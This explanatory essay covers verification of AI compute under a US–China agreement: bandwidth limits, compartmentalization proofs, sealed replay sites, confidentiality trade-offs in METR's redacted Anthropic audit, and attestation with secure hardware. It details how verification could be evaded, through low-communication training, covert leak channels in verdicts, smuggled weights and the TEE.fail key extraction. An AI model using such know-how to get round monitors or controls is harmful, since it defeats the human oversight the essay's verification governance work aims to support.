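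Suppose M has a trillion weights, of which 100 billion are active for each token, and the company limits each request and its reply to a million tokens in total. Identifying one token in a vocabulary of 200,000 takes 18 bits, so a million tokens take up 2.25 megabytes. Processing them takes about 2 × 100 billion × 1 million = 2 × 10¹⁷ operations. The parties might set *I* and *O* at 2.5 megabytes each, and *C* at 10¹⁸ operations to leave room for the part of the attention calculation that this formula omits.

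Now suppose the company wants to train a model of the same size on a trillion tokens. This would be a small run by current standards, since *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design by the verification-tool developer Lucid Computing, uses 40 trillion tokens for its reference frontier run. The company could present the training as a single computation or break it into steps of a million tokens each. Each step would need the current training state, which consists of the weights and their associated bookkeeping. At the 8 to 16 bytes per weight that Lucid Computing assumes, that state would take up 8 to 16 terabytes.

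| | Limit | Largest request to M | Whole training run | One step of a million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 2.5 megabytes | 2.25 megabytes | 2.25 terabytes | 8–16 terabytes |
| Output | 2.5 megabytes | 2.25 megabytes | 1 terabyte | 8–16 terabytes |
| Operations | 10¹⁸ | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 6 × 10²³ | 6 × 10¹⁷ |

The limits on operations and input work only in combination. Treated as a single computation, the run exceeds the limit on operations by a factor of 600,000. A single step stays within that limit but exceeds the limit on input by a factor of at least three million. The prover couldn't avoid sending the state by starting each step from the committed weights, because it would then have to repeat all the earlier training, which needs too much data and too many operations.

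To test the claim, the verifier can pick pairs at random and have the prover recompute them on a machine that holds only the committed files. If a rack's output depended on undeclared learning from earlier requests, this machine wouldn't reproduce it. The paper on compartmentalization calls these protocols "proofs of compartmentalization". It argues that a data centre couldn't pass them while carrying out a frontier training run, even with training algorithms designed to pass them, and that developers wouldn't have to reveal confidential information.

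The property has gaps. Generating practice data satisfies it, because each attempt is an ordinary request. A small adapter might fit within a few megabytes. The parties also have to decide how often the prover may commit to new weights. A company that could replace M every day could train a successor at a hidden site and commit to each new version. A list of approved weights would close that gap, but the experts would have to vet them.

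The boundary should also enclose a fairly small group of chips, because the method depends on traffic that crosses it. Lucid Computing's reference run takes about 10²⁷ operations, which would take a single rack of 72 modern NVIDIA chips about 110 years. Work that never leaves one rack is therefore a minor worry for the largest runs. If the boundary enclosed a whole data centre with hundreds of racks, such a run could happen inside it without sending any traffic across the boundary for the verifier to examine.

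### Bandwidth limits between racks

The parties could also slow training without checking any pairs. Racks usually have two network connections. The slower one carries prompts, replies and occasionally new models, and the much faster one carries gradients between racks during training. Inference can mostly do without the fast network if the model fits in one rack. The Plan A proposal would physically remove the fast network and limit traffic on the slower one. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates that the fast cables carry about 400 gigabytes a second and that governments could securely remove them and install bandwidth limiters with a year's notice.

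Suppose each rack may send 10 megabytes a second. A gradient for a trillion weights, at one byte per weight, is one terabyte, so sending it takes

10¹² bytes / 10⁷ bytes per second = 100,000 seconds,

or about 28 hours. Over the fast cables it takes 2.5 seconds. Standard training exchanges gradients at every step, so a run of 10,000 steps would take about 32 years.

Developers have found ways to train with much less communication. In DiLoCo (short for "distributed low-communication"), each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for many steps before sharing what changed. Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights, was trained with a related method. Each group shared an update every 30 steps, compressed to 1/146 of its size in 32-bit numbers. For a trillion weights, this would shrink an update from 4 terabytes to about 27 gigabytes, and sending it at 10 megabytes a second would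 take 46 minutes. If each step took 10 seconds, the chips would calculate for 5 minutes between updates. Training would take about ten times as long as usual, compared with ten thousand times if the chips exchanged full gradients at every step.

Nobody knows whether these figures would hold for a frontier model. Covenant-72B used 20 copies, and a frontier data centre would need hundreds or thousands. Covenant-72B's developers also didn't train the same model in the ordinary way for comparison, so the loss of quality is unclear. Future methods might need even less communication, so a limit that is adequate when the parties sign an agreement may be too loose a few years later.

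Memory is a further obstacle to training the largest models. The 8 to 16 terabytes needed to train a trillion-weight model would roughly fill the 13.5 terabytes of fast memory in one of Lucid Computing's reference racks. The company's design therefore divides a data centre into pods, each just large enough to serve the largest approved model. It assumes a current frontier model has 6 trillion weights, which fit in one rack for inference. Training a model ten times larger would need the memory of 36 to 71 racks, which would have to exchange data constantly over their limited connections.

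The pods couldn't easily cooperate either, because a router would send each request to a pod chosen at random from at least 100. A message meant for a particular pod would reach it at most one time in a hundred. Lucid Computing estimates that training the larger model would take at least 350 times as long as usual, and probably 1,000 to 10,000 times. Its reference run would normally take 440 racks about three months, so a 350-fold slowdown would stretch it to more than 80 years.

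These estimates come from an analysis that an AI model wrote, and nobody has yet built the design or tried to defeat it. They also apply only to models much larger than today's. Lucid Computing acknowledges that its guarantees are weaker for smaller models and for entirely new training methods. This is a serious limitation, because a developer can improve a model considerably without making it larger, especially by reinforcement learning.

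As with other checks at declared sites, the capacity of a state's hidden chips limits how large a slowdown is useful. The limit is about a thousandfold if the hidden chips have 0.1% of the capacity of the declared ones, and a hundredfold if they have 1%. A tenfold slowdown would be well below both limits.

### What the limits cost video and other services

Ordinary text needs very little bandwidth. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* uses Google's published token counts to estimate that each rack receives an average of about 20 kilobytes a second. For the busiest case, in which a rack reads about 450,000 tokens a second, Lucid Computing estimated 5 to 6 megabytes a second, including formatting.

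| Limit per rack, in each direction | What fits | Time to send a one-terabyte gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 100 kilobytes a second | Text at the average rate for Google's chips | 116 days |
| 10 megabytes a second | Text at full speed | 28 hours |
| 125 megabytes a second | Text, images and search data at full speed | 2.2 hours |

Lucid Computing recommends the highest of these limits because some services move much more data than text services do. Requests with many images could bring in 30 to 60 megabytes a second, and services that convert documents into long lists of numbers for search engines could send out about 10 megabytes a second. A limit of 10 megabytes a second would slow a busy image service to between a sixth and a third of its full speed.

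Video is harder still, because a rack limited to 10 megabytes a second could send only ten generated videos at once if each took up one megabyte a second. Agents that watch a screen and models that control robots need a high limit on incoming video, which a dishonest prover could also use to bring in new weights. Raising the limit tenfold for everyone would weaken the protection in proportion, reducing Lucid Computing's minimum slowdown from a factor of 350 to 35. Putting video models on separate racks with higher limits and replaying more of their work would probably be better.

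Lucid Computing's design has other drawbacks. The pods could only run inference, so an agent's web searches and code would have to run outside them. Engineers couldn't debug software or fine-tune a model inside a pod. Because each request goes to a random pod, the customer's software would have to resend the whole conversation every time, and the new pod would have to process it from the beginning. Lucid Computing thinks text services could adapt with modest changes, but it expects much more disruption to research.

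### The dispute over verifying inference only

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes Plan A, a scenario it recommends but does not forecast. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence and delay its development until 2040. Companies make all AI research public, and many of them advance slowly together. The verification supplement proposes starting with inference-only verification, which would establish that monitored chips do nothing but run permitted models, and adding verified training later.

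The main argument for starting with inference is that it is easier to check. A service runs the same few programs millions of times, so a short list of programs can cover most of the work. Training code changes constantly, and much of its commercial value lies in details that developers keep secret. Inference checks would also make a pause in training much less costly. David (in Somerville) (2026) observes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the tools aren't ready, so a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. With working checks, the data centres could switch back on and serve customers during the pause.

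In *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) warns against putting all or most technical and political effort into inference-only verification. Lui does not call the approach useless or propose going straight to the alternative, training verification, which would check that training stays within agreed restrictions, such as a maximum number of operations. Lui considers training verification arguably more demanding technically, but it would allow some training to continue.

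Reinforcement learning gives one reason for caution. Because so much of it is inference, *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* concludes that limits on traffic alone might hardly slow it, and that a verifier would need at least one of three stricter measures:

- accounting for more than 95% of the computation
- wiping memory every few minutes
- replaying outputs accurately enough to leave less than 0.01% of the traffic for hidden data

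Any one of them would probably make training impractical with current algorithms and delay it by at least a year. An intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, could shorten that delay by producing new algorithms.

Published results fall short of these thresholds. Amodo Design estimated 43 minutes for a wipe without disks, and Rinberg and colleagues' tolerant replays left just under 0.5% of the capacity for hidden data, about fifty times the threshold. Bit-exact replay could meet the threshold if it worked on every service. According to a more optimistic later note in the same article, the measures are feasible at short notice and prototypes of some are expected within months. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a pilot that combines network taps with the *DiFR* method on one rack of NVIDIA chips, and a Lucid Computing test site where a government-funded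 team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results, including failures.

A ban on training also prevents useful changes. If the company discovered that M gave dangerous answers to a new kind of request, it couldn't retrain M to refuse them, and it couldn't retrain S either if S was a model. An agreement would probably need exceptions for safety work, and someone would have to verify that they were used only for that. An inference-only regime with many exceptions would need many of the same tools as training verification.

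Another concern is that developers could quickly redirect their chips to forbidden research if an agreement collapsed. Larsen, who helped write Plan A, discusses Tom Davidson's criticism that the plan would create "dry tinder", a large stock of such chips. Larsen suggests a version that slows AI mainly by limiting computing power instead of algorithms, and says it would be easier to enforce. Larsen's best guess is that a tenfold cut in research computing would slow an intelligence explosion about sixfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 3.5 and 8. Unlike limits on what chips run, limits on the number of chips would reduce what a state could do on the day it left the agreement.

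Verified limits on training would avoid the need for a complete ban, but the tools to verify them hardly exist. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, note that rules based on training operations currently depend on developers' own reports, because no technical method can verify those reports. They argue that cryptographic proofs could fill this gap. A verifier would also have to check that the prover had declared the whole run, since a company could split one large run into several that each stayed under the limit. Checking the history of every set of starting weights would catch this, as long as the prover couldn't bring in weights from elsewhere.

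Verifying inference first is the better choice if governments want to pause training soon, because they could check a short list of approved programs long before they could check arbitrary training code. They should still develop training verification, since companies will be reluctant to accept a pause with no verifiable way to end. Until training checks are ready, the parties could confine permitted training to a few sites with inspectors present, and test each new model before adding it to the approved list.

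## What an audit must keep secret

Whether governments start by verifying inference or training, someone has to examine the prover's models, code and users' conversations. A prover that expects to lose its secrets has good reason to refuse, even if it has obeyed every rule. Baker and colleagues define confidentiality as protecting sensitive information, especially models, data and code, from unauthorized access. They warn that verification without restraint could expose this information, hold back innovation and concentrate power.

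### What to hide, from whom and for how long

That definition leaves the parties to settle which secrets they mean, who counts as unauthorized and when a secret stops mattering.

| Secret | Who should not learn it | Roughly how long it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Competitors, thieves, other states | Until better models are widely available |
| Architecture and training methods | Competitors, other states | Until others work them out |
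| Custom software and batch records | Competitors | Until the company redesigns its service |
| Users' prompts and replies | The verifier, other users, sometimes the company | Possibly decades |
| Military and intelligence uses | Other states | Possibly decades |
| The verifier's choice of records | The prover | Until the prover has committed to its log |
| The verifier's test questions | The prover | As long as anyone uses the test |

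The verifier must keep the questions in test T secret, because a company that saw them beforehand could train M to answer them. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) deals with audits in which the developer wants to hide the model from the auditor and the auditor wants to hide the tests from the developer.

State secrets can leak even if the contents of requests stay hidden. For example, a rival would be interested in how many requests a defence ministry sends during a crisis.

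A domestic regulator that builds no models could safely see more than a rival state could, but attackers might still steal what it holds, so the safest auditor is one that never holds the secrets. METR (2026), the nonprofit evaluator, disclosed that in March 2026 attackers had stolen a key to one of its accounts for public models. In May, attackers tried to reach its internal data through an entry point it had accidentally exposed. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but it considered both incidents near misses and increased its spending on security.

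### What exact replay asks for

To reproduce M's replies bit for bit, an auditor needs the weights, the type of chip, the layout of the model across chips, the software versions and the batch sizes. Together these come close to a full description of how the company runs its service. The layout gives clues to M's architecture, and custom kernels may be why the service is cheaper than rival services. A competitor could multiply the batch sizes by the number of passes to get the number of tokens produced, then use that to estimate the company's sales and its cost per answer.

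Accepting a looser match hardly helps, because the auditor still has to run M. Tests that only compare a service's answers need none of these secrets, but they miss small-scale substitution. The company therefore needs a place where machines can use its secrets without people being able to read them.

### How a sealed replay site works

Cankaya and colleagues outline such a process, which in the example would work like this:

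1. The gateway device at the edge of the cluster hashes the traffic and sends the verifier only the hashes.
2. The verifier picks some hashes at random and tells the company which ones.
3. The company looks up the requests and replies behind those hashes and sends the originals to the sealed site, along with the records needed for an exact replay.
4. Machines at the site run the requests through M again, rebuild the stream of packets and hash it.
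5. The site compares the new hashes with the old ones and releases only the verdict.

A match shows that the company supplied the genuine record and that M produces the reply in it. The verifier never reads a conversation. Because the verifier doesn't have to check every record, the site can be far smaller than the cluster being checked, and so easier to guard. But Baker and colleagues say the field has not yet solved the problem of building small clusters that both sides can secure.

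The company can answer a challenge only if it has kept an index of what each hash covers. In one example from Cankaya and colleagues, each packet carries one token, each hash covers 150 packets, and two successive replies have 120 and 70 tokens. The first hash covers all of the first reply and the first 30 tokens of the second, so the company has to send both conversations to the site. On a busy connection, where packets from many users mix, one such hash could cover parts of 150 conversations. Covering more packets with each hash leaves fewer hashes to store, but each challenge exposes more users and takes more work. If a single hash covered a whole month, the site would have to replay the whole month to check it.

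Stretches can also be too short, since the verifier could guess a text of only a few tokens. To find a safe length, Cankaya and colleagues assume a worst case in which a specialized chip tries 200 trillion hashes a second, or 5.2 × 10²⁰ a month. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, the chip could try every possible three-token sequence and about a third of the four-token sequences in a month. Real sentences are more predictable. If only 1,000 tokens could plausibly come next at each point, the chip could try every plausible six-token sequence and about half of the seven-token sequences in the same time.

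They therefore suggest sending users ten tokens at a time. There are 10³⁰ plausible sequences of ten tokens, and the chip would need about 160 million years to try them all. If each hash covers one such packet, the site can also check a reply without opening other users' conversations.

Ten tokens give no protection when the verifier already suspects what the text is, for instance a passage from a leaked document, because the verifier needs only one guess. Adding an unpredictable value to each packet before hashing would prevent this. But the company could hide a message in values it chose freely, so it would have to commit to them in advance.

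### Whose machines run the replay

If the verifier supplies the machines, it can be sure which program and weights produced the reply. The parties could also let the verifier inspect the program to decide whether it was inference or training. But the company then has to worry that the verifier's machines secretly record or transmit what they process.

If the company supplies the machines, it has much less to fear, but the verifier can't simply trust their results. Cankaya and colleagues suggest surrounding the machines with network taps to control what goes in and out. The verifier would also have to withhold the logged reply until the machines had produced their own, because a match would prove nothing if they could have copied it.

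| | Verifier's machines | Prover's machines |
|---|---|---|
| What the verifier can establish | Which program and weights produced the reply | That committed files reproduce the reply within agreed limits on data and computation |
| What a dishonest verifier could learn | Whatever its machines can smuggle out | Little beyond the amount and timing of traffic |
| What the prover could learn | Which records the verifier picked | The same, plus any secret tests run there |

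The prover's machines are enough for a rule that limits only how much data and computation each request may use. They are unsuitable for running a secret version of T, because the company could record the questions. *Double Blind Evals* proposes using a sealed area inside a chip. This area provides a signed statement about its software, which each side checks before releasing any data. Both sides must then trust the chip's manufacturer.

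### How fast a secret can leak

Suppose the site uses the verifier's machines, and shielding and guards hold hidden transmissions to one kilobit a second, close to the level that Cankaya considers realistic. If M has a trillion weights of 8 bits each, leaking them would take

(10¹² × 8 bits) / (1,000 bits per second) = 8 × 10⁹ seconds,

or about 254 years. Most of the other things at the site are much smaller.

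| Secret | Assumed size | Time to leak at one kilobit a second |
|---|---|---|
| M's weights | 1 terabyte | 254 years |
| Safeguard S, if it is a model with a billion 8-bit weights | 1 gigabyte | 93 days |
| Source code of a custom kernel | 100 kilobytes | 13 minutes |
| One prompt of 5,400 tokens | 12 kilobytes | Just over a minute and a half |
| A 500-word description of a training method | 3 kilobytes | 24 seconds |

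Even if better shielding cut the leak to one bit a second, the description of the training method would still get out in under seven hours.

Short secrets need other precautions. The company could keep them off the site where possible, for example by supplying compiled kernels instead of readable source code, though experts can recover a good deal from compiled programs. Wiping the machines after each session would leave less time for a leak, since a machine that held its data for a year could send out almost four gigabytes at one kilobit a second. For the most valuable methods, the company would probably insist on using its own machines.

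Even the verdicts could carry information. If the site reported pass or fail separately for 3,200 records, compromised machines could encode 3,200 bits in the pattern, enough for about 70 words of plain text. A single verdict for the whole sample would carry only one bit, but the auditor needs to know which records failed so that it can investigate them. An honest company has some protection because it expects every record to pass, so it would notice a string of false failures and could demand a second run.

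### How long to keep users' conversations

The company can answer a challenge only while it still has the original conversation, so it has to keep every conversation until the verifier picks its sample, and the sampled ones until any dispute is over. If the verifier samples 22,400 of the week's records every Friday and a dispute takes three weeks, the company needs to store all its traffic for a week and the sample for about a month. If the verifier sampled daily, the company would need to store all its traffic for only a day.

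Cankaya and colleagues budget for a full year of storage. This would let the verifier go back to the days in question if a whistleblower came forward months later, but it would also leave a year of users' conversations exposed to theft and court orders.

Sampling exposes fewer people, but the number grows over time. If the service answers ten million requests a day and the auditor samples 3,200 of them, a person who sends one request a day has about an 11% chance of appearing in the sample at least once in a year. The site can avoid exposing the other conversations that shared a batch with a sampled one by replacing them with dummy text, at least for models in which only the size of the batch affects the result.

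The EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets a company keep personal data only as long as its purpose requires, and in many circumstances people can have their data erased. A company can keep data it needs to meet a legal obligation, but only if the obligation comes from the law of the EU or a member state. A European law requiring companies to keep audit samples could create such an obligation, but a company acting under a voluntary accord or a foreign government's demand would need another legal ground. Its case would be stronger if the sample was small and it deleted the records soon after the check. Sending conversations to a site in another country could also trigger the regulation's rules on transfers abroad.

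Contracts that promise customers their data won't be retained are harder to reconcile with an audit. If the company excludes these customers from its claim and they account for a fifth of its traffic, sampling the rest gives no evidence about that fifth.

The verifier could instead pick conversations within seconds, while they are still in the chips' memory, and the site could replay them before the company deletes them. Whether this counts as retention would depend on the wording of the contract. Alternatively, customers could keep the text, since they already have their own prompts and replies. The company would store only the hash and the technical records, and ask the customer for the text if the verifier picked that conversation. Auditors would have to treat any missing text as unverified, because the customer might be withholding it to help the company.

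Some services aim to keep conversations from the provider as well. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a system in which anything sent to the provider first appears in a signed declaration that the user can see. In one test, the provider received a report of an investigation that matched its declaration exactly and left out the user's secret. However, the AI model that wrote the report had chosen what to black out, so the secret's protection depended on the model's judgement. For an audit, the declarations are more useful than the redaction. If users could see every verdict that a replay site released about their conversations, they would have less need to trust the people running it.

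### The redactions in METR's report on Anthropic

An auditor with extensive access may still be unable to show the public why its conclusion is right. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for keeping some safety information private: malicious actors could use some of it, and some, such as details about computing and training, is commercially sensitive. The company's answer is to give evaluators deep access and let them publish their evidence and conclusions.

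METR tested this arrangement in 2026 with a study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The study did not examine a claim about a workload, but it raised the same confidentiality problem. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for over eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its work, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

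METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The report disclosed that Anthropic had redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said these details were confidential and might help rival developers move faster.

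The reason is plausible, because evidence about what speeds up research could also help competitors go faster, which would add to the risk that METR was studying. But the same redactions protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed to them.

Readers could still learn that progress had probably accelerated, though the size of the change was uncertain. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of a broad index of model capabilities had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

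The scores of unreleased models matter a good deal to this conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone looking only at public models could attribute the change to a single jump, and that the internal models make that explanation hard to defend. Outsiders can't rerun those models to check the scores. Mowshowitz also points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers had little basis for judging whether the acceleration would continue.

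METR needed confidential access to compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's risk report, which differed. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote in the public version in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, its central estimate was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that an overall speedup above two seemed plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models in question were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

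Redaction did more damage here than it would in an audit by replay. If a sealed site reports that two hashes match, outsiders who trust the site can accept the result without seeing the data, because the procedure is public and leaves nothing to interpret. METR had to use judgement, and it acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. In September, before METR published, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the field can't develop safety standards while it has to rely on opaque judgement. Cotra noted that companies don't yet make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify. Claims about workloads are easier to put in that form, so secrecy interferes less with verifying them.

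METR's right to disclose the redactions was still valuable. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers knew roughly where they were relying on its word.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons business committee, has since asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, citing the sensitivity of the information, but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work." Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December and arguing that reasons for not publishing material don't rule out showing it to a committee in confidence.

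Byrne is right that the stated reason concerns competitors, and a parliamentary committee isn't a competitor. Each additional reader makes a leak more likely, so Anthropic could reasonably ask for conditions, such as requiring members to read the report in a secure room. It could also let a second evaluator examine the same evidence and publish whether they reached the same conclusion. It could set a date for releasing material that will soon be outdated. Publishing a hash of the full report now would reveal nothing, and anyone who later received a copy could confirm that nobody had altered it.

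## Proof by secure hardware

A sealed replay site protects the company's secrets, but somebody has to build it, guard it and run part of the work a second time. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA already sell chips that could supply some of the same evidence while the service runs. These chips can hide a computation from the people who operate them, which is called confidential computing. The computation runs in an isolated part of the machine called a trusted execution environment, or protected environment for short. The chips can also sign statements, called attestations, about the software they have loaded.

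### From a key in the chip to a signed report

If the company in the example ran M and S inside protected environments, an auditor could check one of its servers from a distance:

1. At the factory, the chip's maker builds in a secret key and issues a certificate that lets anyone recognize the key's signatures.
2. When the server starts, the chip confirms that the maker has signed its firmware (its lowest-level software), then hashes the other software as it loads.
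3. The processor encrypts the environment's memory with keys that the operator never holds, and sets up encrypted links to the GPUs.
4. The auditor sends a random number, and the server returns a signed report containing that number and the hashes.
5. The auditor checks the signature against the maker's certificate, the number against the one it sent, and the hashes against a list of approved software.

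The hashes usually form a chain, as *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains. The chip starts from a fixed value and updates it for each component *x*:

new value = hash(old value, *x*).

The final value depends on all the components and their order, so one short string can identify everything from the firmware to the serving program. The random number prevents the company from reusing a report it saved before changing the software.

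*How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes how outsiders can check the approved list too. A provider publishes its source code along with the hashes of the finished programs, and public logs store the signed reports. Months later, an auditor can look up which software was running on a given day. These logs contain no conversations, so the provider can keep them without keeping its users' data.

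### What a valid signature establishes

A valid report shows that a genuine chip's key signed a statement that certain software had loaded, and that the signing happened after the auditor sent its number. According to *EnclaveX* (2026), a report from an NVIDIA Hopper GPU also shows that NVIDIA made the chip and that the chip's confidential mode is on. The report covers M's weights only if the approved software hashes them and adds the hash to the report. All of this assumes that nobody has stolen the key.

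The signature doesn't show that the software is safe. *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (Kang, 2026) describes an approved program that returns the correct reply but also copies the user's prompt into a log that the operator can read. Kang's team audited six inference systems that use attestation and found nine recurring kinds of failure. In some cases, the check passed even though the service was running a different model. In others, nobody had checked the settings, or there was no evidence that the processor and the GPU had worked on the same request.

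Someone has to read the software before approving it, and can miss problems. Kang and collaborators have tried to replace some of this reading with mathematical proof. They proved that one service, running a model with 0.6 billion weights, sends each reply only through the encrypted channel of the client that requested it. They also proved that a small, widely available inference program cannot create, change or delete files. Both programs are much simpler than the software behind a large commercial service.

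A signature also doesn't cover chips that didn't sign. If 9,900 of the company's 10,000 chips return valid reports, the auditor learns nothing about the other 100. Each valid report describes only the software loaded when the chip last started. The chip could have done other work before then, and could do so again after a restart. To detect this, the auditor would need to send challenges at unpredictable times, and the approved software would need to record how long it had been running.

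### Support for many chips

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* stated in April 2026 that confidential computing on GPUs didn't yet support workloads spread over several GPUs. Its source was a report from a year earlier, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), which also said that NVIDIA had suggested adding this support in its next generation of chips.

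That generation has made the claim out of date. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran large models on eight B200 chips in one server, with encrypted links between the chips. NVIDIA says its newer Vera Rubin system extends the protection across a rack of 72 GPUs, and that the platform's chips are in full production. VentureBeat describes Vera Rubin as the first system to protect an entire rack this way.

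A service like the company's mostly needs protection within a rack, because each copy of the model can fit in one. The difficulty described in the April paper still applies to large training runs, because they spread over hundreds of racks. Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers, which they expect to be harder to protect.

### The cost in speed

Asad and Grunseid ran each workload twice on the same machine, with protection on and off.

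| Workload | Chips | Loss of speed with protection on |
|---|---|---|
| Inference with adapted software | 1 | Under 1% in most tests |
| Inference with a 229-billion-weight model, long replies | 4 | 1.5% |
| The same | 8 | About 3% |
| The same, with replies of only 256 tokens | 8 | 14% |
| Inference with standard software | 1 | 34–39% |
| Training | 8 | 10–13% |

Protection hardly slows the calculations. Most of the avoidable delay arises when the CPU sends work to the GPU, because sending each kernel takes about 16 microseconds instead of 3.5. In a simulated decode pass, the CPU sent about 181 kernels one by one, and protection made the pass 2.4 times as long. When the software bundled all the kernels into one instruction, protection made the pass only 4% longer.

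Encryption between chips is harder to avoid. It reduced the capacity of the links by 10% to 18%, so training, in which chips constantly exchange results, loses more speed than inference with long replies. A service that writes only short replies can lose as much speed as training, because the most time-consuming exchanges between chips happen while the model processes the prompt.

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company in this business, but earlier results were similar. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) cites an overhead of under 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion weights and almost none for one with 70 billion. With well-adapted software, the overhead of ordinary inference is therefore well below the 10% that Cankaya considers acceptable for verification. The overhead of training is slightly above 10%.

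Confidential mode can also interfere with other checks. It switches off NVIDIA's detailed profiling and some of its timing functions, because these could leak protected data. In one of Asad and Grunseid's tests, a protected chip drew 545 watts instead of 577, so a verifier with a power meter would need reference readings taken in the same mode. Some kernels must also exchange results between chips differently, which might affect rounding, so the auditor should record whether protection was on for a bit-exact replay.

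### Services that already use it

Apple uses protected environments in Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests from its devices. Meta uses them to process WhatsApp messages with AI, and the inference provider Tinfoil uses them too. These companies mainly want to assure users that the operator can't read their data, but the same signed reports can help an auditor identify the software.

The share of AI traffic that runs this way is probably small. Miller estimates that providers specializing in protected environments handle at most 0.5% of the roughly 25 trillion tokens a day that pass through OpenRouter. OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing private inference, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had already published papers on the idea. Ansari found in September that the main providers didn't offer attested inference through their APIs, and rated attested inference "near-term",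 meaning it needed roughly two to three more years of work.

### Safety tests inside a protected environment

A protected environment can also connect a test result to the model that customers later use. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure for a developer and an auditor who don't trust each other. In the example, the company would load an encrypted copy of M into the environment, and the auditor would load T. The environment would run the test, release only the overall score, and sign a statement linking that score to the hashes of M and T.

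When the company later deployed M, another protected environment would check the hash of the weights against the one in the published statement, and run M only if the two matched. It could then sign every reply, linking the reply to the user's prompt, M and the test score. A user could check this link without seeing M or T.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud service with a Llama model with 8 billion weights, compressed to four bits per weight. They ran 500 prompts from each of three tests, covering general knowledge, summarization and toxic requests. The prototype was very slow because it used CPUs instead of GPUs.

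| Where the model ran | Tokens a second | Cost of 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Protected environment, ordinary processor | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| Ordinary processor, no protection | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| GPU, no protection, uncompressed model | 202 | $0.12 |

The protected test thus cost 2.2 times as much as an unprotected one on an ordinary processor, and about 48 times as much as one on a GPU. (The factor of 21.7 in the paper's summary compares the unprotected processor with the GPU.) The compressed model answered 51.4% of the knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed one. Schnabl and colleagues expected GPUs with confidential mode might reduce the overhead to a factor of five. The Blackwell measurements suggest it could now be a few percent.

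Other projects apply the same idea to different parts of an audit. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) puts an AI auditor inside a protected environment so that it can examine a company's code without revealing trade secrets, although for now the auditor calls AI models that run outside that environment. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) uses attestation to show that a safeguard ran. For S, this would be better than occasional spot checks, because the approved software could block any reply that S hadn't screened. Attestation still wouldn't show whether S was good at spotting dangerous requests.

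### The case against trusting the signature

An attestation should persuade a skeptic only if nothing except the genuine chip can use the chip's key. Both the chip's maker and its owner could undermine this condition.

The maker certifies the keys, so a dishonest one could certify a false key or design a chip that misreports its software. Outsiders would struggle to notice. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a study of NVIDIA's system, calls the system proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. The owner might have to replace even an honest maker's chips if someone broke their cryptographic method, because it is partly built into the hardware.

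Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on chips from several makers, so that each party can rely on the maker it trusts. This makes a false result harder to produce, but it puts M and T on more machines, and a single compromised machine could leak them. The approach helps less between rival states. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American, so a Chinese verifier would have to trust companies under the control of the government it was checking. An American verifier would have the same problem with Chinese chips. Inspectors could in principle scan a chip and compare its layout with a published design, but Baker and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem.

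The owner can physically reach the chips. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack that extracted secret keys from Intel's and AMD's protected environments. SecurityWeek reported that the stolen keys could also undermine NVIDIA's confidential computing, allowing someone to run AI workloads without any protection. CyberInsider put the cost of the equipment at under $1,000. The attack takes about three minutes, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), but the attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system.

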